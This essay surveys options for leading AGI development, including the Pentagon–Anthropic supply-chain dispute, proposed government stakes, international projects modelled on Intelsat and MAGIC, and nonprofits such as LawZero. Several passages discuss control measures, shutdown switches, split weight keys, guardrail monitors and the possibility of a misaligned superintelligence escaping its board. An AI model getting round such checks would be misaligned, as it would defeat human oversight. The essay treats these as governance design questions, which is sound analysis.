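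The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a supplier might disable its software during an operation. Officials were also worried because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic said the episode reflected a misunderstanding. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

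The government acted as though it had a use for the company. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used Mythos in June. *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 19 June the president said Anthropic had behaved very responsibly. Hegseth had refused two weeks earlier to reconsider his decision, and the designations remained in place.

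The courts then ruled differently on the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and blocked the wider bans. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018.

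The majority's reasoning would give the government strong leverage over any AI supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Anthropic said it had no hidden switch to turn Claude off. The judges answered that its good intentions made no difference and that it shapes each new version of Claude through training. Every developer does the same with its own models. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

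On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands until a court overturns it. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, but the Pentagon has not shown that this pressure can make a developer drop its restrictions.

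### Trump's talk of stakes

On 5 June 2026, days after the senator proposed his levy, Trump confirmed that officials were also considering taking stakes in AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites reports that the White House had discussed the idea with Sam Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to a fund, which might pay dividends to American households.

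The Financial Times reported on 2 July that OpenAI had offered the US government a 5% stake. Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give the same share (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026). Anthropic and the administration denied that they had discussed a stake in Anthropic. In the interview of 28 September, Trump said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that." By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly known to have given the government any shares.

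If the government sold OpenAI's 5% at the March price and divided the money among about 340 million Americans, each would get about $125. The senator's 50% would bring each person about $1,250. Norway's oil fund, which Zuckerman gives as a model, holds more than $390,000 for each citizen. A stake in OpenAI would approach that amount per person only if the company became many times more valuable. That might happen if it built AGI, but until then the public would hold a risky investment that pays little.

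### The regulator as shareholder

A regulator's conflict of interest grows with the size of the government's stake. If blocking an unsafe model reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, or about $85 billion, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on a 5% stake and about $43 billion on a 50% stake. Officials who had promised voters a dividend would have a reason to hope the model was safe.

The conflict of interest would be worse if the government owned shares in only some companies. If it had owned part of OpenAI when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Anthropic's investors could reasonably have asked whether the government was protecting the public or its own shares.

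Supporters of stakes can reply that the conflict already exists, because the federal government takes 21% of corporate profits in tax and so gains when AI companies prosper. But the tax applies to all firms, so it doesn't give officials a reason to favour one developer over another. Equal stakes in every leading developer, as Altman reportedly suggested, would also reduce favouritism among them, though the government would still benefit if the group succeeded against newcomers and free models. Zuckerman warns that a fund might mainly protect AI companies from regulation and competition, and Techdirt describes the proposed shares as a payment to avoid attacks from Trump.

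An independent fund could manage the shares without voting them or having contact with the regulator. This would help with the conflict, but it would remove the control the senator wants ownership to provide. A government that cares more about income than control could raise that income through taxes and keep its regulators out of the share market.

### When Beijing might take over

Many American analysts assume that China could nationalise its AI companies overnight. The Cairo Review essay argues that Beijing has the power but less need to use it, because it can already direct companies through permits, contracts, access to compute and the Communist Party. A takeover could also drive away the researchers and slow the work that make the companies useful. The essay names five conditions under which China might take harder measures:

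1. One company becomes indispensable but resists state guidance, especially on military or security uses.
2. A model contributes to a serious cyberattack, a biological threat or political unrest.
3. China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten its supply of compute.
4. An American or allied developer passes a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private firms whose aims differ from the state's.
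5. Chinese developers move too much of their compute or ownership abroad.

Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licences, compulsory access to models and direct instructions, and would seize a company only if these failed. American progress could bring about the fourth condition whatever Chinese companies did, so an American project that seemed close to superintelligence might cause the state takeover in China that the project's supporters already fear.

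### The case against state leadership

If a national government led AGI development, whoever held office would control AGI. A president could use it to watch opponents or reward friends, and a law written for a trusted leader would still apply under their successor. AI could also make a coup easier. The ruling that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic is evidence that the danger is real, though the appeals court found no retaliation in the designation it reviewed.

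Aschenbrenner argues that a government has a constitution, courts and a tested chain of command, while a private company might have only a chief executive with a weak board. Voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI. This argument is persuasive for a project that legislators and judges can see, but much less so for a secret one, because courts can't rule on an order that nobody outside the project knows about, and voters can't punish whoever gave it.

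Rival states may also react badly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that an American Manhattan Project for AI could provoke China to sabotage it. The Cairo Review essay finds that each country already reads the other's moves as preparation for war. Chinese analysts cite the engineers at the NSA and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, although the essay reports no known evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved with their own military industry. A national project would also exclude other countries from ownership, giving them less reason to want it to succeed.

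Aschenbrenner thought a clear American lead would make a deal with China possible, because the United States could offer to share the benefits in return for limits on dangerous uses. This would require China to believe the offer and wait for it while falling behind. Leaving AGI to private companies may not reassure Beijing either, if it already regards them as part of the American state.

The third problem is staff. The jhallard essay describes a scenario in which a government gradually forces a developer to obey. It first demands access to an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then demands a newer one, which refuses some military tasks because of how the company trained it, so the government compels the company to remove the refusals. A few senior researchers leave, and the rest work more slowly and cautiously. Investors become nervous, and the company can no longer pay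 for the compute it has ordered. The government rescues the company, adding board seats, clearances and more classified work, and ends up controlling a developer that is no longer at the frontier.

Some premises of this invented scenario are true. California law lets researchers move freely to rivals, and many are already rich enough to leave on principle. According to the essay, Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but still had not caught up when the essay was written. The civil service pay that Schneier and Sanders propose would make hiring even harder.

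A government that had the staff's support might do better. Many leading physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and AI researchers who feared a reckless rival might accept secrecy and lower pay for the same reason. The state could also have a contractor employ the staff, as it does at most of its national laboratories, to avoid civil service pay scales. And if AI did most AI research, losing people would matter less than losing compute, which a government can seize. That would make a takeover easier, but by then the system would also be more dangerous to whoever lost control of it.

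## The case for an international project

Supporters of an international project agree that AGI is too important to leave to companies, but they want several governments to share control because they believe no single country should control superintelligence. If one government ran the project, every other country would have no vote on how to use the result. Supporters also argue that countries that own part of a project have less reason to race against it.

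### The argument for sharing control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how a single project could become, in practice, a world government. Whoever builds AGI first must decide what rules it follows, and the obvious choice is to let the project's own board settle any question the rules leave open. If an intelligence explosion then turned AGI into superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm foreign armies and stop rivals from building superintelligence themselves. Other countries would have only the powers the board chose to give back.

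Several things could prevent this. The system might be misaligned, in which case the board wouldn't control it either. Progress might be slow enough for rivals to catch up, or might depend on chips that other countries make. Forethought claims only that nobody can yet rule out an explosion fast and concentrated enough to produce a world government. A private company is the least likely leader to reach this position, because its own government could step in. If a government led the project, only other countries could step in, and they might have to threaten war.

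The more seriously one takes this scenario, the stronger the case for involving several governments, because if one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought also favours an arrangement with a fixed end date, because people will be better able to design a permanent one later, with AGI's help. Each country's votes should be fixed in advance, because AGI might let a country add citizens very quickly, perhaps as digital minds, and one vote per person would reward whichever country grew fastest.

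More controversially, Forethought would limit control to a coalition of democracies. It argues that moving from a single ruler to such a coalition would give hundreds of millions of people a say instead of one, while extending control to all 8 billion people would multiply that number by only about ten. But the second step would add more than seven billion people, who would otherwise bear the risks of a system they had not agreed to. Forethought's stronger argument is about feasibility, since the United States is unlikely to accept a worldwide vote and pressing for one might lead it to go ahead alone.

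The second reason for sharing control is to reduce racing between countries. Other countries would have less reason to steal model weights, cut short their own safety tests or attack the project's data centres if they had a share of the profits and a believable promise that their independence would be respected. If members also agreed not to train frontier models outside the project, they would stop racing one another, though they might still race against countries that stayed out.

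### Who joins, who votes and what the members ban

The idea has had support inside the industry. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that major governments could set up a project that many current efforts would join. It didn't say which governments would take part or how they would make decisions. Later proposals differ mainly on those points and on whether members would ban frontier work elsewhere.

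| Design | Who joins | Who votes | Is outside frontier work banned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European "CERN for AI" | Mainly European countries, with companies as partners | At CERN itself, each member country has one vote | No |
| MAGIC | Any country, ideally including the United States and China | Not specified | Yes, above a limit on training compute |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founding countries, then others that buy shares | Member countries, in proportion to their shares | Yes for members, with trade penalties for others |
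| UN project | Potentially every country | Depends on the UN body in charge | Only if countries agree to a ban |

Since 1954 CERN has given physicists machines that a single European country would struggle to afford. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for an AI equivalent in July 2024. Two months later, in *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues urged the EU to pool its money and researchers to build trustworthy models, and to share the benefits among the governments and businesses that took part. Pataki and Reddel, two of its co-authors, put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) set out a fuller plan in *Building CERN for AI*. The Commission has taken up a smaller idea, a European research council for AI in science called RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the CERN for AI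 plans, thinks RAISE could become the research arm of a CERN for AI.

The European plans aim largely to catch up with the United States and China. They would give Europe more influence but also add a competitor to the race. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, uses the same name for a larger project, a single civilian effort that pools the resources of many countries and companies. He acknowledges that this definition leaves open the project's members, legal status and even basic goals.

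The proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would go furthest in stopping AI development elsewhere. One highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member countries would order cloud companies to refuse any training run that uses more than a set number of calculations, initially 10²⁴. Members would later track advanced chips and deny them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

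MAGIC would start by trying to build models that are provably safe and only as capable as existing ones. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The ban would give it time to do this, because no competitor could lawfully overtake the consortium. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to such a ban. They also give no voting rule, so it is unclear who would decide that a model was safe enough to extend. This is a serious gap in a plan to put all advanced AI under one body.

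A UN project would have the best claim to speak for everyone, and it would be more likely to include China. But each country has one vote in the General Assembly, whatever its size, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its resolutions. The United States faced a similar choice over satellites in 1962 and kept the negotiations out of the UN because it expected the Soviet Union to delay them and developing countries to demand equal votes.

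### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat is the best evidence that governments can jointly run a project with both commercial and strategic value. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it chose partners because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would build a private network that served only rich countries.

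In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States in the venture. Comsat then managed Intelsat and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members earned a return on their investment and could use inventions from the jointly funded work royalty-free.

The interim agreement of 20 August 1964 gave each member votes equal to its share of the costs. Negotiators based those shares on forecasts of international telephone traffic and let the United States count its calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) lists 19 prospective members. The United States had 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each.

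The United States could win an ordinary vote by itself. On fourteen important matters, however, the countries in favour needed at least 73.5% of the vote, which was 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member, the United States, held. The other members had only 39% between them, so none of these matters could pass without the United States. But the United States also needed European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%. If the members couldn't agree on certain budgets, contracts or launches within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

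Newcomers could take no more than 17% of the votes, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 50.6% (83% of 61%), still a majority. In practice, the members settled most questions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969.

America's partners accepted these terms partly because the interim treaty provided for a new negotiation. Talks on a permanent agreement began in February 1969. It opened for signature in August 1971 and came into force in February 1973, three years after the interim treaty's target date. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), each member's share of the investment followed its actual use of the satellites, and no representative on the board could cast more than 40% of the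 votes. A substantive decision needed either four representatives with two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the representatives, however few votes they had. This second route ended the American veto, because the other representatives could outvote the United States if no more than two of them sided with it.

Comsat stopped managing Intelsat in 1979, and by 1996 it held only 19% of the investment, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Competition from fibre-optic cables and other satellites weakened Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

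The Soviet Union and eight allies did not join Intelsat and founded their own network, Intersputnik, in November 1971. Intersputnik remained small and did Intelsat little harm, but even a small rival AGI project might cause a catastrophe. The United States also had an unusual means of limiting competition. From 1965 a presidential directive barred American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat, and Europe had no rocket of its own for such satellites until 1979. The nearest equivalent today is control over advanced chips, which the United States shares with its allies.

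### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

Will MacAskill's 2026 design for Forethought uses the same arrangement as Intelsat. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have a real say in a few major decisions. *The International AGI Project Series* (Forethought, 2026) argues that a narrow role for the partners makes American agreement more likely and leaves less room for bureaucracy.

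The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, the most important chip maker, to make it easier for China to take part. Taiwan could join later under the name Chinese Taipei, as it did with the World Trade Organization. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares, and he would invite China and the EU to become members. He admits that such a small group of founders is unfair to most of the world, but doubts that the United States would accept a broader one.

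The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the research, and it would own the models they produced. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. This might bring AGI sooner, but MacAskill would accept that if it gave the project a large enough lead to slow down at the dangerous stages. The project would also be easier to fund if it started early. If the trend continues, he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and a project ten times that size would be very hard to fund.

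Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to shutdown switches. If the technology allowed, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece of the key, so that nobody could unlock the weights without two thirds of the founders. Mathematicians have known since 1979 how to divide a key so that any six of nine pieces recover it, while five reveal nothing about it.

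Members could not train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved and inspectors confirmed that the model would not learn to automate much AI research. The limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and could change as training became more efficient. Countries outside the project that also respected it, and did not attack members, would be "in good standing". They would receive:

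- cheap access to some of the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products
- a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty
- part of the profits, from shares reserved for them.

Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade with members. The reserved shares, 10% of the total, would be split in two, with half divided equally among qualifying countries and half allocated by population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion, these shares would pay $100 billion, or about $14 per person for the roughly 7.4 billion people outside the nine founders. The United States would receive $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American, but it would also have to invest in proportion to its stake. The trade rights and the promise about sovereignty would probably matter more to most countries than the dividend.

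### Working through the votes

The United States would own 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to shares, and most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself.

Under MacAskill's proposal, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include what values to train into the AI, when to release a model and whether to publish its weights.

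If every share carried a vote, the United States would need at least 14.7 points from others. The eight other founders have 15, so all nine together would just reach two thirds, with 67. They could pass anything on their own, but if one of the eight refused, the remaining founders would usually need a few votes from the newer members.

The draft treaty attached to the proposal makes the first condition much weaker. Companies may buy shares, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 points on sale, only 77 would count:

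52 ÷ 77 = 67.5%

The United States would then have more than two thirds by itself, as it would at the start, before the project had sold any shares. The outcome depends on who holds the rest and on whether the reserved shares carry votes, which the draft doesn't make clear.

| Who buys the 23 points | Do the reserved 10 points vote? | Total votes | American share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
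|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two rows, the founders' condition is the only check on the United States. It is a substantial one, because the United States would need five of its eight partners, so any four could block a major decision, however small their combined shares. But the draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. Since amending the treaty is itself a major decision, an American government with 67.5% of the votes could lawfully rewrite the rest of the agreement.

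This looks like a drafting slip, since the main proposal explicitly includes the founders' condition and MacAskill describes the specifics as a best guess. Adding the condition to the treaty would easily correct it. The treaty could also cap any country's votes at 40%, as Intelsat eventually did. The United States might reject a cap, but the founders' condition would only slightly reduce its power over day-to-day matters.

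### Why the United States might agree

Partner countries could share the cost, supply researchers and guarantee the project first claim on advanced chips. Some American researchers might also prefer working for a coalition to working for their own government alone. If these benefits didn't persuade the United States to work with them, the partners could refuse to sell it chips or chip-making machines, or threaten to build a rival project, much as European countries created Airbus to compete with Boeing. The Netherlands has particular leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

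MacAskill accepts that many of these threats are far from anything countries would do today. He thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed an intelligence explosion was close, because a country left out might then lose all power over its future. But he considers it more likely that American leaders will see AI as something like electricity or the internet, which would give them less reason to share control.

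### Keeping secrets with many members

Each new partner gives foreign spies another government to infiltrate. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who told the Soviet Union about the plutonium bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British team. Britain had cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance. But a purely American staff would not have kept the secret either, since Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviets, was born in New York.

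Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that inclusion conflicts with security. They would let every country join the ban but admit few people to the most advanced research. Those people would work in separate groups on machines with no internet connection, accept strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and agree not to do similar work after leaving. MacAskill relies partly on the Five Eyes' existing arrangements for sharing secrets, though four of the nine founding countries he proposes are outside that alliance.

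Splitting the key to the weights would help against a thief who copied stored files. It would give less protection while a model is running, because the chips then need the weights in usable form, and whoever controlled the building might be able to copy them. Special hardware can keep data encrypted outside the chip, but it would have to withstand a government with physical access and plenty of time.

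### Whether a treaty would come in time

Intelsat's members signed their first agreement two years after Congress passed the Comsat law. According to Forethought, they moved fast for a treaty because the United States was in a hurry, few parties took part, and they postponed their hardest disagreements. But Aschenbrenner thought AGI was plausible by 2027. If he was right, a negotiation that began in early 2027 and went as quickly as Intelsat's would probably finish too late.

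One remedy is to prepare the treaty text before a crisis. Another note in Forethought's series proposes that the United States pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses agreed thresholds, and convene other countries to draft the necessary treaties. According to the note, enforcement might not work. A month is also very little time to write treaties from scratch, so the pause would be most useful if governments already had a draft.

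MacAskill's other remedy is an interim agreement, which members would have to replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. An interim agreement worked for Intelsat because everyone expected Europe to catch up with American technology and so to have more bargaining power later. But an AGI project could make the United States much stronger than its partners, leaving them little power to insist on fairer terms when the agreement was replaced. The partners therefore need their protections from the beginning.

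### China outside the project

A Chinese developer is only about three months behind the best American public model. If China stayed out of the international project, the project might have to keep racing or depend on restricting China's supply of chips. Cutting China off from AI-related trade could also convince Beijing that the project was a weapon against it. MacAskill lists racing and conflict among the dangers of leaving China out.

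He would encourage China to join as a non-founder, because he assumes Washington would refuse it founding status. China could buy at most 23% of the shares. Even with the support of every country that held reserved shares, it would have 33% of the votes, just short of what it would need to block a united group of founders. China would give up independent frontier training in return for a share of the profits, without gaining a veto. It might accept if it were falling far behind, but it isn't as of December 2026.

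MAGIC would deal with this problem by having the United States and China lead the coalition together. That would make a worldwide ban much easier to enforce, but would require two governments that distrust each other to share their most sensitive technology. Negotiators could also ask less of outsiders. Another note in the Forethought series suggests restricting mainly the ability to automate AI research, while encouraging uses such as forecasting that help people manage the risks. China would then give up less by joining the ban if developers can separate these abilities, which the note describes as uncertain.

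### If the host seized the project

The United States would have half of the project's data centres on its soil, and probably the companies and most of the staff. It could let its partners pay for AGI and then take over the data centres. MacAskill's shutdown switches and divided key are meant to prevent this. The draft treaty also says the AI's rules should keep it from being loyal to any one country or person, so that it would not automatically obey a government that seized it.

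He doesn't specify whether each founder could use the shutdown switches alone. If so, any one of nine governments could halt the project, and a hacker would need to break into only one of them. If all nine had to act together, the United States could block a shutdown. Letting any three founders stop the data centres would avoid both problems. The divided key would also let six of the other eight founders unlock the weights without American consent, which Washington would be unlikely to accept.

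The United States might reject the switches too. MacAskill therefore offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. Neither version would erase what the American staff had learned, so after a shutdown the United States could start again with other chips at home. It would lose time, though, and the other founders could stop selling it equipment. The safeguards would work best before the project built AGI. Afterwards, a few weeks' use of the system might make the other founders' threats irrelevant.

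Bostrom prefers to rely on private shareholders in many countries, because he thinks a host government would hesitate to take property from its own investors. MacAskill also sees well-regulated private development as a serious alternative. He tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries that it would make decisions badly, concentrate too much power and be unlike anything governments have tried. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, because he now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that companies would solve alignment because customers want AI that does what they ask. Either would reduce the need for governments to take on such a difficult project.

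## The case for universities, nonprofits and open research groups

Companies owe their investors a return, and governments want an advantage over their enemies. Universities, nonprofits and volunteer groups are under neither pressure, so in principle they could more easily slow down or abandon an AGI project. They also have a tradition of publishing their methods and criticising one another's work. A company researcher who finds a serious fault in a new model may delay the launch that pays their salary. University researchers can advance their careers by publishing such findings, and a professor with tenure can embarrass a powerful developer without losing their job.

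The difficulty is money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit company in 2019 because donations would not pay for the compute it wanted. Anyone who wants a nonprofit to lead has to explain who would fund it and what would stop the funder from taking control.

### Bengio's network of laboratories

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he proposed a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. The laboratories would exist only to defend humanity against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not a person gave them those goals. Because such a system might outwit human defenders, the laboratories would build safe AIs to help with the defense.

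Governments would provide most of the money but not run the laboratories. They would negotiate the funding jointly, under rules forbidding the laboratories from using AI to gain military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and possibly pool compute. The laboratories would share their progress with one another and pass on safe, useful discoveries to universities and companies, for example in medicine.

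Bengio rejects for-profit laboratories because investors would push them to expand, which can conflict with safety. For example, an AI that can't act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He rejects state-run laboratories because a government might use the technology against other countries or its own opponents. He wants several laboratories so that if one of them created a rogue AI, or one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of similar strength.

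The plan gives up some of the usual advantages of academic work. Bengio would keep the defensive methods confidential, because attackers who read about them could design ways around them. The laboratories could criticise one another, but the public could not check their work. He also wants the defensive AIs to be more intelligent than the rogue ones. The network would therefore have to work at or beyond the frontier, with the high costs that involves, and would be a candidate for lead developer even though its stated purpose is defence.

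### What LawZero has done

Bengio founded a nonprofit laboratory, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025. It had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab*). By August, a grant from the Gates Foundation had brought the total to more than $35 million (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

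The Canadian government later signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In July LawZero was still a small team (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). A letter of intent from one government is much less than the joint funding that Bengio proposed in 2023. DeepSeek's October 2026 funding round alone raised about 450 times what LawZero had collected by August 2025.

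LawZero is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions and explains evidence but has no goals of its own. A summary on Yoshua Bengio's website outlines a formal argument that such a predictor could be safe. The predictor would train on statements with their context attached, so that it could distinguish "someone wrote this" from "this is true". It would learn to estimate how probable a claim is given all the evidence, and could therefore predict what an agent would do without being an agent itself.

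The predictor could be used as a guardrail on other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, an agent proposes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of harmful actions and 0.1% of harmless ones. It would almost certainly stop at least nine of the ten, but it would also block about 1,000 harmless actions. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

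This would give a nonprofit an important role without requiring it to win the race. But a guardrail has to correctly assess what the agent is doing, which becomes harder as agents improve, so LawZero may still need a model close to the frontier. A user could also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action, so the predictor's safety would depend partly on who controlled it.

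### What open groups have built

Ai2 makes some of the strongest fully open models (weights, code and data). It has about 200 staff, according to the Seattle news site GeekWire. Its main model of 2025, Olmo 3 Think, has 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that training took about 56 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They assume a price of $2 per chip for each hour:

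1,024 chips × 56 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $2.75 million

This leaves out salaries and the research that produced the recipe. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the institute then trained the model for another 21 days on 224 chips to make Olmo 3.1 Think. At the same price, that extra training would add about $226,000.

The Swiss model Apertus is larger, with 70 billion weights. The team trained it on Alps, a supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and *Apertus* (2025) credits a grant of computing time from the national supercomputing centre. The team included text in more than 1,000 languages and left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI training, choices that suit a public service more than a race. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Apertus scored 27.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score about 25%. Olmo 3.1 Think scored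 57.5%, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3, which is the same size as Olmo, scored 67.3%.

EleutherAI's volunteers never built a model as large as GPT-3. Their largest, from 2022, had 20 billion weights against GPT-3's 175 billion, and the cloud company CoreWeave supplied the chips. The group has had more influence through research tools. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of small models with copies saved throughout training, so that researchers could see when a model learned or memorised something. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) says Pythia became one of the most widely used sets of its kind. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners published eight terabytes of openly licensed text, along with two models of 7 billion weights each to show that the text was good enough for training.

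Groups that train a model on many owners' computers have to work around slow internet connections. In a data centre, chips exchange updates after every step. This would take too long over the internet, so each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then average their changes. Prime Intellect's 2024 run used at most about 112 H100 chips at once, roughly a ninth as many as Ai2 used for Olmo 3. In 2025 the company used scattered computers to improve a model with 32 billion weights that Alibaba had already trained. For its next, larger model, it started from Zhipu AI's weights and used a single cluster of 512 chips. The method may still improve, in which case governments would find such runs hard to inspect or stop, because no single site or owner would be essential.

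Small models have become very cheap to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model with about 2 billion weights that a small laboratory trained on consumer graphics cards for less than $5,090. The laboratory aimed to match a small Alibaba model from 2024, so the low price is little evidence of what it would cost to catch up with the frontier.

### Olmo against Grok 4

The most encouraging comparison for these groups comes from Stanford HAI, which reports that Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think achieved results "comparable" to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with a tiny fraction of the weights. Its main example is AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Olmo scored 78.1% (about 23 of 30 questions) and Grok 4 scored 92.7% (about 28), so Olmo made about three times as many mistakes. The testers also differed, since Ai2 measured its own model and the firm Artificial Analysis measured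 the others.

Stanford HAI attributes Olmo's result to better selection of training data "alone". But Ai2 says the extra 21 days of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, raised the AIME score by at least five points.

The comparison shows that a nonprofit could get fairly close to a five-month-old frontier model on problems with clear right answers, using a training run that cost about $3 million, but not that Olmo could do the same range of work as Grok 4. Grok 4 is itself far behind the frontier of December 2026. Nathan Lambert, who led much of Olmo's later-stage training, rates the Olmo models less highly than Stanford HAI does. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he calls them "far from the frontier" even for their size and says that fully open methods for later-stage training are falling further behind.

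### How researchers came to depend on companies

Even public projects rely on companies for compute. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) credits engineers from Nvidia and the computer maker HPE with essential help in training Apertus. Ai2 used its grant from Nvidia and the National Science Foundation to buy a computing system that came online in May 2026. GeekWire reports that the system runs on Nvidia chips and that a private cloud company manages it.

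Some groups save compute by starting from a company's weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a 70-billion-weight model for South-East Asian languages that AI Singapore, a national programme, adapted from Meta's Llama. The adaptation took about 76,000 chip-hours, an eighteenth of what Olmo 3 needed. AI Singapore could do this only because Meta had released Llama's weights, and it had no say in how Meta trained Llama.

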